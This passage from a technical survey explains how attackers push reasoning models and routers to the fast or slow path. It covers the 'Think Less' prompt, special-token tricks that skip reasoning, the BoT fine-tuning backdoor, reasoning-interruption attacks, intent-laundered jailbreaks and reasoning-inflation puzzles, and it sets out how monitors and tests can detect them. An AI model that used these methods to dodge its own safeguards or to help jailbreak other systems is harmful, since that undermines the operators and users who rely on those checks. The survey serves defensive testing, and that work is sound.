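Besides filtering requests, an operator can flag users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. If a tenth of ordinary requests go there, and each is independent of the last, five requests in a row from an honest user would all go there only once in 100,000 times. Someone using an attack text on every request would therefore stand out almost at once. The operator can then raise that user's threshold until a normal share of their requests reaches the strong model, whatever text they are using.

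Real requests aren't independent. A mathematician may ask only hard questions, and Shafran and colleagues note that a personal threshold would misjudge people until the router had seen enough of their requests. An attacker can also stay just below the level that triggers the alarm, which limits the damage but doesn't stop it, or spread the requests over new accounts.

This kind of monitoring is far weaker against suppression. With the same router, an honest user who sends ten requests has a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten go to the weak model, so the monitoring can't distinguish that user from an attacker who has pushed ten harmful requests to it.

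*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that the router ignore the user's text and use information that the application controls, such as the type of task, the customer's account tier and a fixed list of cases that always need the strong model. Adversa AI gives similar advice. An attacker then has no score to optimize prompts against, but the operator can no longer separate easy from hard requests within one type of task and so loses part of the savings from routing.

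### What a router test should report

A test should report the share of requests that moved up, the share that moved down, and the number of requests used to calculate each. The dangerous direction depends on the product. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Someone trying to misuse that system wants to stay on the stronger model, so an upward attack, which elsewhere would just raise costs, becomes the safety failure. Alongside the results for the optimised attack, the test should report those for random text, plain instructions and the single best text.

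The report should also name the data used to set the threshold and give the share of test requests that reached the strong model before any attack. A threshold set on one kind of request can fail on another, as Shafran and colleagues' chat threshold did on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting a new threshold for each benchmark, but a live router with one threshold for mixed traffic can't do that. Bhatti and Vaddina mainly criticize safety tests of routers for the same kind of mismatch.

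Testers should state whether the attacker could see the router's scores, threshold or training data, how many requests the attacker sent while preparing, and whether the attacker knew about the defence. They should also state whether the attacker used any supposedly unknown router to build the attack, and give the date and version of the router tested. Some operators retrain a router on its own past decisions, and *Smart Model Routing* warns that an attacker who sends enough requests may bias the next version, so a result for such a router holds only until the next retraining.

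## Testing whether a model can be made to cut its own reasoning short

When the model decides how long to think, a tester has no router score or routing decision to record. Any text the model reads can change both its answer and how much it reasons. The tester's best evidence is the number of reasoning tokens billed.

### Asking for less thought

OpenAI researchers tried to make two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, cut their reasoning short. Their study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), mainly examines whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. In its mathematical tasks, the researchers instructed the model to ignore a marked block of text, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer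 plus one.

One known attack shows the model many examples of itself giving the answer the attacker wants. Sixty-four examples were enough to beat the models when they reasoned briefly, but the attack became less effective as they reasoned longer. The researchers therefore added a prompt, found by human testers, that was meant to shorten the reasoning. They called this the "Think Less" attack and compared it with the 64 examples alone to isolate the effect of the added prompt.

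The attack worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. The paper gives the results only as charts, which highlight the tasks where the added prompt raised the success rate by more than 25 percentage points. The prompt also shortened o1-mini's reasoning far more than o1-preview's, which probably explains most of the difference. But the researchers tried only one such prompt, and they acknowledge that another might work on o1-preview.

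According to Zaremba and colleagues, the defender has one advantage because the attack is observable. The provider knows how many reasoning tokens each request used and can flag an unusually small number. This is easiest when requests need similar amounts of reasoning. If a service checks tax returns and normally spends 3,000 tokens on each, a return that gets 40 stands out. In a general chatbot, 40 tokens may be right for an easy question, so the provider also needs to estimate how much reasoning each request needed. The study did not build or test such a monitor.

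The researchers also checked whether their other attacks had been shortening the reasoning unnoticed. In most cases the amount of reasoning did not change significantly, and in some it increased. Testers can do the same check by recording the number of reasoning tokens in every jailbreak test, because a jailbreak that succeeds after full-length reasoning worked against the model itself rather than the trigger.

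### Ending the reasoning before it starts

Open reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, use special tokens, units of text reserved for formatting, to mark where their reasoning starts and ends. The answer comes after the end token. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so if that text already has a start token followed immediately by an end token, the model tends to skip the reasoning and answer. *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2025 workshop paper by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, calls this the unthinking vulnerability.

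They first demonstrated it by editing the chat template, the fixed format software puts a conversation into before passing it to a model, so that every question ended with an empty pair of marks. They tested seven open models: four of different sizes distilled from DeepSeek-R1, plus Light-R1, Open-R1 and QwQ-32B. On 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the models skipped their reasoning 90% to 100% of the time. Output length and accuracy both fell by about 80%.

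Outsiders can't edit the template, so Zhu and colleagues searched for a short string they could add to the end of a question to make the model write the empty pair of marks itself. With full access to the model and a separate search for each question, this worked on 73% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and the test set. A single string, found using ten questions, worked on 83% to 98% of new ones. Strings made on two of the DeepSeek models worked on 73% to 94% of questions put to a third.

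Those last figures have the same weakness as the transfer results for routers, because the surrogates were closely related to the target. The attacker also has to know which marks the target uses, so the researchers say the method can't currently be applied to closed models such as OpenAI's o1. Where it does apply, it is the easier attack to carry out because the attacker doesn't have to touch the training data, as one of the researchers points out in a talk, *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models* (Wu, 2025).

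Zhu and colleagues tried to train the smallest DeepSeek model to recover from these attacks by fine-tuning it on examples that begin by skipping the reasoning but then reason in full. This cut the template edit's success rate from 100% to 71% and the added strings' from 100% to 77%. They don't report testing any attack designed against the repaired model, so even these modest gains may overstate the protection.

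All these experiments measured loss of accuracy, mostly in mathematics. They show that an attacker can push a request onto the fast path, but not that the fast path then gives harmful answers.

### A backdoor that switches reasoning off

An attacker who can influence fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, can choose the phrase that stops its reasoning instead of searching for one. The first version of *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five open models on about 400 examples. Half were normal, and the other half had a chosen phrase at the end of the question and no reasoning before the answer. Afterwards the models skipped their reasoning on 93% to 100% of questions that contained the phrase and reasoned as usual on at least 96% of the others. One of the phrases was an English question that few readers would find odd.

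That phrase lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 93% to 25% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 53% to 17% on the AIME. The model lost only 3% of its accuracy on basic problems but 83% on expert problems, so a tester who uses only easy questions could miss the backdoor.

For the same model, problems and kind of backdoor, the first version of the paper implies a relative loss of 73%, while the later version reports 28%. The later version used different settings, and the difference that probably matters most is output length. In the first version, a triggered answer from this model averaged 18 tokens. In the later one, outputs on MATH-500 shrank by 88%, which would still leave room for a short worked solution in the answer. If so, the model had stopped reasoning in the section reserved for it but not altogether. Testers should count the tokens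 in the answer as well as the reasoning tokens. Otherwise, they will wrongly conclude that a model has stopped reasoning when it has moved its reasoning into the answer.

Zhu and colleagues tried three existing defences in the first version. A filter for odd words in the input caught most random strings but only 7% of the natural phrases. A scanner for backdoors in finished models detected few of them. Fine-tuning on 50 clean examples did not remove the backdoor, and in the later version recovery training lowered its success rate only from 100% to 98%.

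The remaining fix, which neither version tested, is to vet the data before training. A simple check could list the poisoned examples in this attack because they all lack reasoning, but it would also list many harmless ones, since developers who want a model to answer easy questions quickly train it on examples without reasoning too. The attacker could also leave a sentence or two of pointless reasoning in each example. And vetting can't help an operator who downloads a finished model. The researchers warn that attackers might distribute backdoored models as improved versions of popular ones.

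Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors in reasoning models, that checking a model's reasoning for signs of tampering won't work when the model produces no reasoning. Forcing the model to reason may not undo poisoned training either. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) used poisoned reasoning data to plant a different behaviour, inserting advertisements, which appeared about 80% of the time regardless of how many reasoning tokens the model had.

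### Using the same weakness on purpose

Zhu and colleagues argue that operators can benefit from the unthinking vulnerability. In their system, Monitoring of Thought, a small model (GPT-4o-mini in the tests) reads the request and then checks the main model's reasoning every 200 tokens. When it judges that the reasoning is sufficient, or that the request needed none, it inserts the end mark and the main model answers. On four DeepSeek models, the system cut output by 55% to 74%, and accuracy stayed level or rose slightly in most cases. Including the monitor's cost, the average saving was about half.

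Given a different instruction, the monitor stops the reasoning when it turns towards harmful content. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against the largest DeepSeek model fell from 34.5% to 0.3%. On two similar sets it fell from 46% to 4% and from 41% to 3%. The reported safety tests don't show how often the monitor would interrupt honest requests about sensitive subjects. The monitor is also a new deliberation trigger that reads the attacker's text, and the researchers did not test attacks on it.

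Zhu and colleagues stop the reasoning early because long reasoning can itself lead to harmful content on these models. Requiring a minimum amount of reasoning could therefore make one model safer and another less safe.

### When the model never reaches an answer

In a different fault, the model completes its reasoning but gives no answer. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found in *Process or Result?* that certain prompts containing long passages of reasoning made DeepSeek-R1 stop after its own reasoning and return an empty answer. Later work used this fault to attack applications that feed outside text to the model. It proposed that the prompt made the model write the end mark too early, so the answer landed in the space reserved for reasoning and nothing came after it.

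Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this explanation and rejected it. They first made the model write the end mark early on purpose. The reasoning continued inside the answer, so the answer was not empty. They then set a very low limit on the length of the answer during an attack. The number of reasoning tokens barely changed, so the reasoning section could not have contained the answer. Finally, they took the reasoning from a successful attack and asked the model to continue it. The model produced nothing until they added the end mark, and then it wrote a coherent answer, so the mark had been missing rather than early.

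An operator could repair this by detecting an empty answer, adding the missing end mark and letting the model continue. Cui and Zuo did this to find the cause, but they did not evaluate it as a defence. Blocking early end marks would not help.

They also turned their first experiment into a new attack, which makes the model write the end mark almost at once and then reason at length inside the answer until it reaches the limit. The hostile text is 109 tokens long, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier attack. They tested it on 50 questions from each of three sets, using DeepSeek's own service and a copy of the model hosted by Volcano Engine. Under the best conditions for the attack, an average of 96% of answers lacked the correct result.

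In the logs, this attack looks like suppression, because most runs recorded fewer than 50 reasoning tokens. But it saves no computing, because the model fills the answer with thousands of tokens of misplaced reasoning. An alarm for short reasoning should catch the attack, but responding by making the model reason more would only use more computing. Cui and Zuo proposed checking answers for stray marks and telling the model in the system prompt to ignore them, but tested neither defence.

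### Taking the marks out of untrusted text

Several of these attacks depend on formatting marks, so one possible defense is to remove the marks from anything a stranger has written. Well-built software already does part of this. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) explains that only the chat template should be able to produce special tokens. If a user types the characters of a mark, the software should break them into ordinary tokens that only look similar.

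This protection has gaps in practice. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examined 256 tokenizers, the programs that convert text to tokens, from models in use and found that the marks for reasoning and tool use can still be forged under the recommended setting. It proposed changing the conversion step so that typed text can never produce a control token, and tested this on five models. The result it emphasized was for forged conversation turns, where this change stopped the attack.

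Splitting a mark into ordinary tokens also leaves the model with text that resembles the mark. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested forged chat formatting in general. On Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, the split version succeeded 57% of the time, 35 points less often than genuine special tokens. Cui and Zuo's attack may also have worked with a split mark. DeepSeek's published code turns the typed end mark into eleven tokens instead of one reserved token. If the live service did the same, the attack succeeded without forging the reserved token, because the model went on to write the mark itself.

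An operator can go further and delete the characters altogether, but the filter has to match the deployment. Cui and Zuo found that the mark that worked on DeepSeek's own service failed on two other companies' copies of the same model, which recognised a different mark. Deletion also does not stop text that imitates a model's reasoning without depending on marks. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) hid instructions written in a model's own style of reasoning in material that AI agents read. Their attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, and they concluded that stripping the marks is an unreliable defence. These attacks hijacked the agent and did not aim to shorten its reasoning, but the same filter would have to stop both kinds of attack.

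### Models that choose their own effort

As a baseline in their 2025 experiments, Zhu and colleagues told five models in plain words to answer without thinking. Four ignored the instruction every time, and the fifth, Marco-o1, obeyed it 56% of the time, so the researchers needed a search or a backdoor. Those models are now old, and current ones differ in this respect. Anthropic says Claude responds to such requests, so an attacker may need no special tokens if the product accepts these requests from anyone.

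It is unknown how far a hostile request can exploit this. A limited search found no published suppression test on a 2026 model that sets its own reasoning effort, though one may exist. The closest work is *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026), which compares six settings, from encouraging reasoning to forbidding it with increasing strictness. One setting turns off the official reasoning mode but asks for step-by-step work in the answer. These are controls an operator would use, and the paper does not test an attacker trying to hide a harmful request behind them.

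A tester can fill part of the gap with ordinary access to a model. The tester chooses requests that normally get long reasoning and can run the three-way comparison proposed for GPT-5's router, using a plain sentence that asks for a quick reply as the test phrase. The tester records the number of reasoning tokens, the length of the answer and whether the answer is wrong or harmful, and repeats the runs at each effort level. Small samples will miss moderate effects. If the model reasons on 95% of unaltered runs and the attack lowers this to 80%, the tester needs about 75 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester should also put the same sentence in a document the model reads, since a model might follow it from a user but ignore it there.

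If the attack works, the obvious fix is to require a minimum amount of reasoning on certain requests, whatever the message asks, but none of the studies here tested this as a defence against suppression. The requirement can also backfire when the danger comes from text the model reads rather than the user's request. On Qwen3-8B, *Same Bytes, Different Authority* found that injections with split marks succeeded 21 to 39 points more often with reasoning on than off. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that injections also succeeded more often with reasoning on in nearly all its scenarios for Qwen-Flash.

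## Checking that longer reasoning stops disguised harmful requests

A suppression attack does harm only when the fast path answers a request that the slow path would have refused. To check for this, a tester can send the same harmful requests down both paths and count how often each gives a harmful answer. The overall harm rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by each path's share of the requests, as in the earlier formula for two paths of unequal safety.

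Suppose the fast path fails on 36% of harmful requests and the slow path on 19% (figures from an OpenAI test described below). If 95% of the requests go to the slow path, the harm rate is 0.05 × 36% + 0.95 × 19%, or about 20%. An attacker who cuts the slow share to 20% raises the harm rate to about 33%. The increase equals the share of requests moved (75%) times the gap between the two failure rates (17 points). If the gap is zero, suppressing slow reasoning gains the attacker nothing. Several studies have found models whose slow path fails more often than the fast one, and for those models suppression makes the system safer.

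### Clear rules

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from Zaremba and colleagues, whose Think Less attack appears in the previous section. They raised the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models against the attacks or telling them what to expect. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, the attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

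In the mathematical tasks, for example, attacks that included more examples of wrong answers succeeded more often, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero with enough reasoning. In another test, the model answered factual questions using a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to print a particular word. Longer reasoning cut this attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

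More reasoning did not always make attacks less successful. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low effort, apparently because the model had not reasoned enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. Success rose with a little more reasoning, then fell again. Attacks using images were harder to defend against. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures altered to fool Google's Bard also fooled an image-capable version of o1 46% of the time, and that the rate was still 39% at the highest effort shown.

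Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs to respond safely under attack. It must be able to separate instructions from other text, safety rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They say their work shows that extra reasoning helps with the last but does not address the other three.

### Forty human attackers

OpenAI also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without telling them which level they faced. They tried to get erotic, illicit, extremist or self-harm content that broke OpenAI's policies, and collected 20 successful prompts for each level. A success took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest effort, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. With 20 successes per level, the random error on each average is probably about a fifth of its value, so the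 highest effort roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but the exact factor is uncertain.

The researchers then tried every prompt on the four levels it had not been written for. From the lowest effort to the highest, the prompts succeeded 36%, 30%, 21%, 20% and 19% of the time. A middle level of effort therefore resisted reused jailbreaks about as well as the maximum, but the highest level did best against people who could keep adjusting their prompts.

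These transfer rates probably exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. The prompts tested at the lowest level included 20 that had already worked at the highest level, while those tested at the highest level included 20 that had only needed to work at the lowest. A fairer comparison would use the 60 prompts tested at both levels, but the study does not report separate results for them.

Each of these prompts had also worked at least once already, so the rates are much higher than an attacker could expect from a new attempt. On the averages above, a new attempt succeeded about 9% of the time at the lowest effort and 4% at the highest. With those rates, the same cut in the slow share would raise the harm rate from about 5% to 8%. The proportional increase is similar, but reporting only "20% to 33%" would overstate how often attacks succeed.

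### Requests with the intent removed

Extra reasoning gave little protection when the attacker rewrote a harmful request to hide its purpose. Zaremba and colleagues had a language model attack a target model on a list of harmful topics. The attacking model had up to 25 attempts at each topic and, after each failure, received a description of the target's response. Removing the stated intent was usually one of the first things it tried, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort.

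The researchers do not regard this as a failure of robustness. Much of the information was dual-use, with both harmless and harmful uses, and a neutral question about it may deserve an answer. Their automatic grader compared each answer with the original harmful request, so it could mark an answer as harmful even if the answer complied with OpenAI's policies. In one example, a request for help with undetected plagiarism became a question about how people had plagiarised in the past. The model gave a general description, which the grader counted as assistance, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

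One part of the study supports this explanation. The researchers ran the same automated attacker, with the same freedom to write any prompt, against unambiguous rules taken from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Its attacks succeeded less often as reasoning increased, so the clarity of the rules probably explains the difference.

But the study does not report how many of the successful attacks produced answers that human judges would have cleared under the policy, so readers cannot tell how many revealed real gaps. The human attackers also kept finding prompts that worked at the highest reasoning effort, so long reasoning does not stop every policy violation.

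*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) removed openly incriminating wording from three standard sets of harmful requests while trying to preserve their intent and details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench, and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT. An answer counted as a success only if a language model judged it both unsafe and practical. This should exclude answers that were merely vague, which makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to grading errors. However, an automatic judge can still mistake general information for real help, and the experiment did not vary the amount of reasoning.

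The low starting rates also show a problem with using these datasets to test a trigger. If a model refuses nearly every request because the wording is obviously criminal, the fast and slow paths will both look safe, and the tester will learn nothing about requests that hide their purpose.

To find out which explanation applies, a tester can have people grade the answers without knowing the reasoning level. The graders should record separately whether each answer breaks the written policy and whether it would substantially help with the original harmful request. If an answer helps but breaks no rule, the policy has a gap that longer reasoning cannot be expected to close. If it breaks a clear rule, more reasoning might have stopped it. An attacker has no reason to attack the trigger if the slow path answers a disguised request as readily as the fast path.

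### Cases with unusually long reasoning

Raising the requested effort helped on average, but not in every case. At each effort level, Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning to the median case. Attacks succeeded more often in the long cases at every level but the lowest. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker also sometimes found distraction attacks, which bury the request among unrelated work and can lead to abnormally long reasoning.

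The comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning caused the failures. A confusing prompt could both lengthen the reasoning and make a mistake more likely, and an early refusal would end the reasoning quickly. The same caution applies to Yang's (2026) finding in *The Cost of Thinking* that harmful answers tended to follow longer reasoning than safe ones. To learn whether extra reasoning helps, testers should therefore compare requests by the effort level they assigned, since the number of tokens used depends partly on the prompt. For monitoring, unusually short or long reasoning is worth checking.

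### Models that are less safe when they reason

Yang tested several models with reasoning on and off, using four known jailbreak methods on AdvBench and HarmBench. Reasoning made most of the attacks more successful. On AdvBench, AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreaks automatically, succeeded against Qwen3-8B 22.9% of the time with reasoning off and 40.2% with it on. The other three methods' success rates rose from below 1% to between 2% and 9%. Some attacks became less successful, such as AutoDAN on a commercial Qwen model, where its success rate fell from 38.3% to 29.2%. Yang's AutoDAN results for four Qwen3 models are almost identical on the two benchmarks, which looks like a copying error, so they should count as evidence from only one benchmark.

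Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, found a much larger effect on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. They made open models skip their reasoning by adding the end-of-reasoning mark right after the question, much like the template edit in the previous section. QwQ-32B's refusal rate rose from 10.7% to 59.7%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.3% to 89.1%. A suppression attack meant to get past the safeguards of these two models would therefore have increased refusals. Refusals rose much less in other models. OpenThinker-32B went from 5.8% to 9.4%, so it was unsafe with or without reasoning.

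Turning reasoning off is not a free defence. QwQ-32B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and problem solving, fell from 72.9% to 48.2%.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports lower safety rates with reasoning than without it for Qwen3-8B (52.0% vs. 75.6%) and a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model (75.0% vs. 99.8%). It suggests that each reasoning step gives an attacker another chance to persuade the model. This explanation is plausible, but the figures alone do not establish it.

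The largest comparison, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), covers 32 open models, and its results are more mixed. Reasoning helped Seed-OSS-36B, GLM-4.5-Air and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models resist stronger jailbreaks, but it made the Pangu model and several Qwen3 models more vulnerable.

Reasoning helped most consistently when the attacker could write the beginning of the model's reply, which some services allow developers to do. In one such attack, tested on AdvBench, 35.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses were harmful with reasoning off, and none were with it on. An attacker with this access would therefore gain much by also switching off reasoning.

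### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define a failure. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests in 45 categories, four models averaged 16.3% unsafe responses with reasoning and 9.3% without. When only the final answers were counted, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%, so most of the gap came from harmful material in the reasoning. The example in Yang's instructions to his automatic judges also treats the model's reasoning as part of the answer, so his figures may also include failures that appear only in the reasoning.

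Whether harmful reasoning matters depends on who can see it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, give a simple argument for expecting more leaks from longer reasoning. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing harmful material, the chance of a leak within L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each reasoning token has a one in 10,000 chance, p, of revealing something harmful, the chance that the reasoning does so at least once is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A constant p is unrealistic, since a model that has decided to refuse is unlikely to reveal anything afterwards. Still, in tests that scored only the reasoning of open models on harmful requests, safety fell by 20% to 40% as the models were allowed to reason for longer. A product that shows users the full reasoning should therefore treat it as output.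 For a product that hides the reasoning, the final answer matters more, although attackers may still extract the reasoning, and an agent may use a tool before it has finished reasoning.

Another difference is whether the model has a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues repeated parts of the OpenAI study on 12 open models, with reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In one test, they told the models to ignore instructions hidden in a document, and the share that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75% as its reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning did not similarly improve refusals of harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. The prompts in the first test stated the rule, but for harmful requests the models had to rely on rules learned in training.

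That training varies. OpenAI trained its reasoning models to reason about written safety rules. In a sample of o1's reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues published, the model starts by noting that its answer must comply with OpenAI's policies. Yang searched the reasoning of the models he tested for phrases that announce a safety check and found them in fewer than 0.5% of cases, though his list of phrases was narrow and he may have missed other checks. If these models seldom check a request against safety rules, giving them more time to reason will not help much.

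Yang then placed a short safety instruction at the start of the reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, AutoDAN's success on AdvBench fell from 40.2% to zero, and explicit safety checks appeared in 69% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning. Yang tested the instruction against the same four attacks, but not against an attacker who knew about it. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) also found that, in models that can process images, guiding the first steps towards safety worked better than suppressing or cutting short the reasoning. These results suggest that the content of early reasoning matters more than its length.

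Yang also claims that the models mostly recognized when a request was harmful, because about 80% of their harmful responses contained phrases associated with refusal. This is weak evidence, since his list of these phrases includes "is not" and "never", which occur in almost any long text.

As a broader explanation, McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps only if the model can already follow instructions on the kind of input the attacker uses. They tested this with images designed to make models repeat a hostile message. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the image made the attack much harder on the model with the most training against altered images, but easier on the model with the least. The explanation fits o1's weak results on images, but the researchers did not test it on disguised requests in text.

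Some comparisons also change more than the amount of reasoning. For the DeepSeek-distilled models, which cannot turn reasoning off, Yang used different models as the fast versions. Changing the model can itself have a large effect. Li and colleagues found that distillation alone raised a Llama model's attack success rate from 7.9% to 58.6% under one attack on AdvBench. For a router that switches between two separate models, comparing those two models is the right test, but the operator cannot tell from it whether reasoning caused the difference.

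Even with a genuine on/off setting, the "fast" results may include some reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that hybrid models still produce signs of deliberation when the user turns reasoning off. Any such reasoning would make the measured difference smaller than the true one. The OpenAI study compared low effort with high effort, while most of the others compared no reasoning with some. A model could become less safe with a little reasoning and safer with a lot, as happened briefly in the multiply-by-seven attack, but Qwen3-8B's flat results do not fit that pattern.

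### Measuring both paths

The table applies the harm-rate formula to six of these results. The last two columns assume that a suppression attack cuts the share of harmful requests on the slow path from 95% to 20%. For the SORRY-Bench rows, the slow rate counts only final answers.

| Model and test | Source | Fast path fails | Slow path fails | Harm rate before attack | Harm rate after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
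| o1-preview, reused human jailbreaks (lowest and highest effort) | Zaremba and colleagues | 36% | 19% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AdvBench, attacker writes the start of the reply | Li and colleagues | 35% | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SORRY-Bench | Li and colleagues | 15% | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, SORRY-Bench | Li and colleagues | 7% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench with AutoDAN | Yang | 23% | 40% | 39% | 26% |
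| QwQ-32B, WildJailbreak | Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 89% | 87% | 50% |

In the last three rows, forcing every harmful request onto the slow path would increase harm. The rates also vary by attack, so averaging over all jailbreaks could hide the one that makes suppression worthwhile.

Testers should therefore measure both rates on the product itself. They should include harmful requests worded to conceal their purpose, and run each request several times at each fixed effort level, on the model the product would use for that path. They should then repeat the fast runs with the suppression text attached, because that text may change how readily the model complies as well as which path the request takes. If the trigger uses a model to recognise attacks, they should test that model separately. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that reasoning did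 not improve the detection of hostile prompts for any of the Gemini, Claude and GPT models it compared, although the test allowed only low effort or 1,024 reasoning tokens.

The number of test requests also limits what a tester can conclude. With 80 prompts on each path and failure rates of 36% and 19%, the 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, treating the two sets of results as independent. An attack that moved 75% of requests to the path that fails more often could therefore raise the overall failure rate by anywhere from about 3 to 23 points.

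## Measuring how much reasoning a hostile user can force

An inflated reply can be correct and harmless, so a tester has to measure how much extra work the model did. Counting only reasoning tokens can miss most of that work. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on ten models, eight of which reason before answering. AutoDoS, an older attack, averaged 11,585 tokens per reply across the ten models but fewer than 1,200 reasoning tokens across the eight, because it mostly made the answers longer. Completion tokens, which include both reasoning and answer, are a safer measure.

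The split between reasoning and answer tokens can also be unreliable. On AIME competition math problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 9,591 completion tokens, of which Liu and colleagues counted only 2,375 as reasoning. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number, and a model hardly needs the remaining 7,000 or so tokens to present it, so the count probably misses most of Claude's reasoning.

Amplification compares the number of tokens an attack causes with a baseline, such as the number for an ordinary request to the same model. Liu and colleagues instead use "amplification ratio" to mean the number of tokens a model generates per input token. Latency, the time until the reply is complete, matters more to the person waiting, but it depends on the hardware and its load, so latencies from different studies are rarely comparable.

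Testers should also record whether the answer stays correct. When the attacker asks a question that has no answer, the right response is to say so quickly, and testers can instead count how often the model does this. Neither of the two studies here that relied on such questions reports that number.

### How the baseline changes the result

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short puzzles that other models would reason about at length. It wrote 150 puzzles at each of three maximum lengths: 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The 256-token version worked best on average, with 18,759 completion tokens per reply. The average for reasoning tokens alone was higher, at 19,263, because that average excludes the two models that don't reason.

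For comparison, the researchers sent the same models short factual questions from SimpleQA, trickier reasoning questions from SimpleBench, and problems from the 2024 AIME. The table shows the ratio of tokens per reply under attack to tokens per reply on each set.

| Model | Tokens per reply under attack | Relative to SimpleQA | Relative to SimpleBench | Relative to AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 18,759 | 16× | 4.4× | 1.6× |
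| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24,701 | 62× | 5.8× | 2.6× |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 6,783 | 5.5× | 4.5× | 3.1× |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 21,646 | 28× | 9.0× | 1.9× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21,538 | 27× | 3.4× | 1.2× |

Claude looks eleven times as vulnerable as GPT-5 when the baseline is factual questions, but slightly less vulnerable when it is competition mathematics. The SimpleQA column compares the reasoning an attack forces with the reasoning used on a trivial question, while the AIME column compares it with the reasoning used on about the hardest thing an honest customer is likely to ask. The same puzzle is a greater threat to an operator whose customers mostly ask trivial questions.

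Liu and colleagues' main result is that their attack causes six to seven times as many tokens as benign requests. They get this by averaging the SimpleQA and SimpleBench figures with equal weight, although they used 100 SimpleQA questions and only 10 from SimpleBench. Weighting every question equally would raise the ratio to about 13.

The rows for commercial models are also rough because the researchers tested those models on only a tenth of each set, to avoid burdening the services. That works out to one SimpleBench question and three AIME problems for the baselines, and 15 puzzles, each run three times, for the attacks.

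Ranking the attacks by output tokens per input token changes the order again. The 128-token puzzles averaged 59 input tokens and 17,096 output tokens, a ratio of 287. The 256-token puzzles drew longer replies but had a ratio of only 104. AutoDoS replies were ten times as long as SimpleQA replies, yet AutoDoS had a ratio of 2.2 and SimpleQA a ratio of 36. The measure comes from network attacks in which a tiny message triggers a large reply. On a chatbot that limits the number of messages, a longer prompt doesn't use up more of the attacker's limit, so tokens per request is the more useful figure.

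A test's limit on reply length can also determine its result. Liu and colleagues stopped the open models' replies at 32,768 tokens. One of those models, Nemotron-3-Nano, averaged 32,530 tokens on the 128-token puzzles, so nearly every reply must have reached or approached the limit, and nobody knows how long the model would have continued. The average means little without the limit and the share of replies that reached it.

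### Puzzles that never resolve

The puzzles exploit a model's tendency to keep trying. If a puzzle's conditions contradict each other, or each step leads back to an earlier one, the model can keep checking and revising without settling on an answer.

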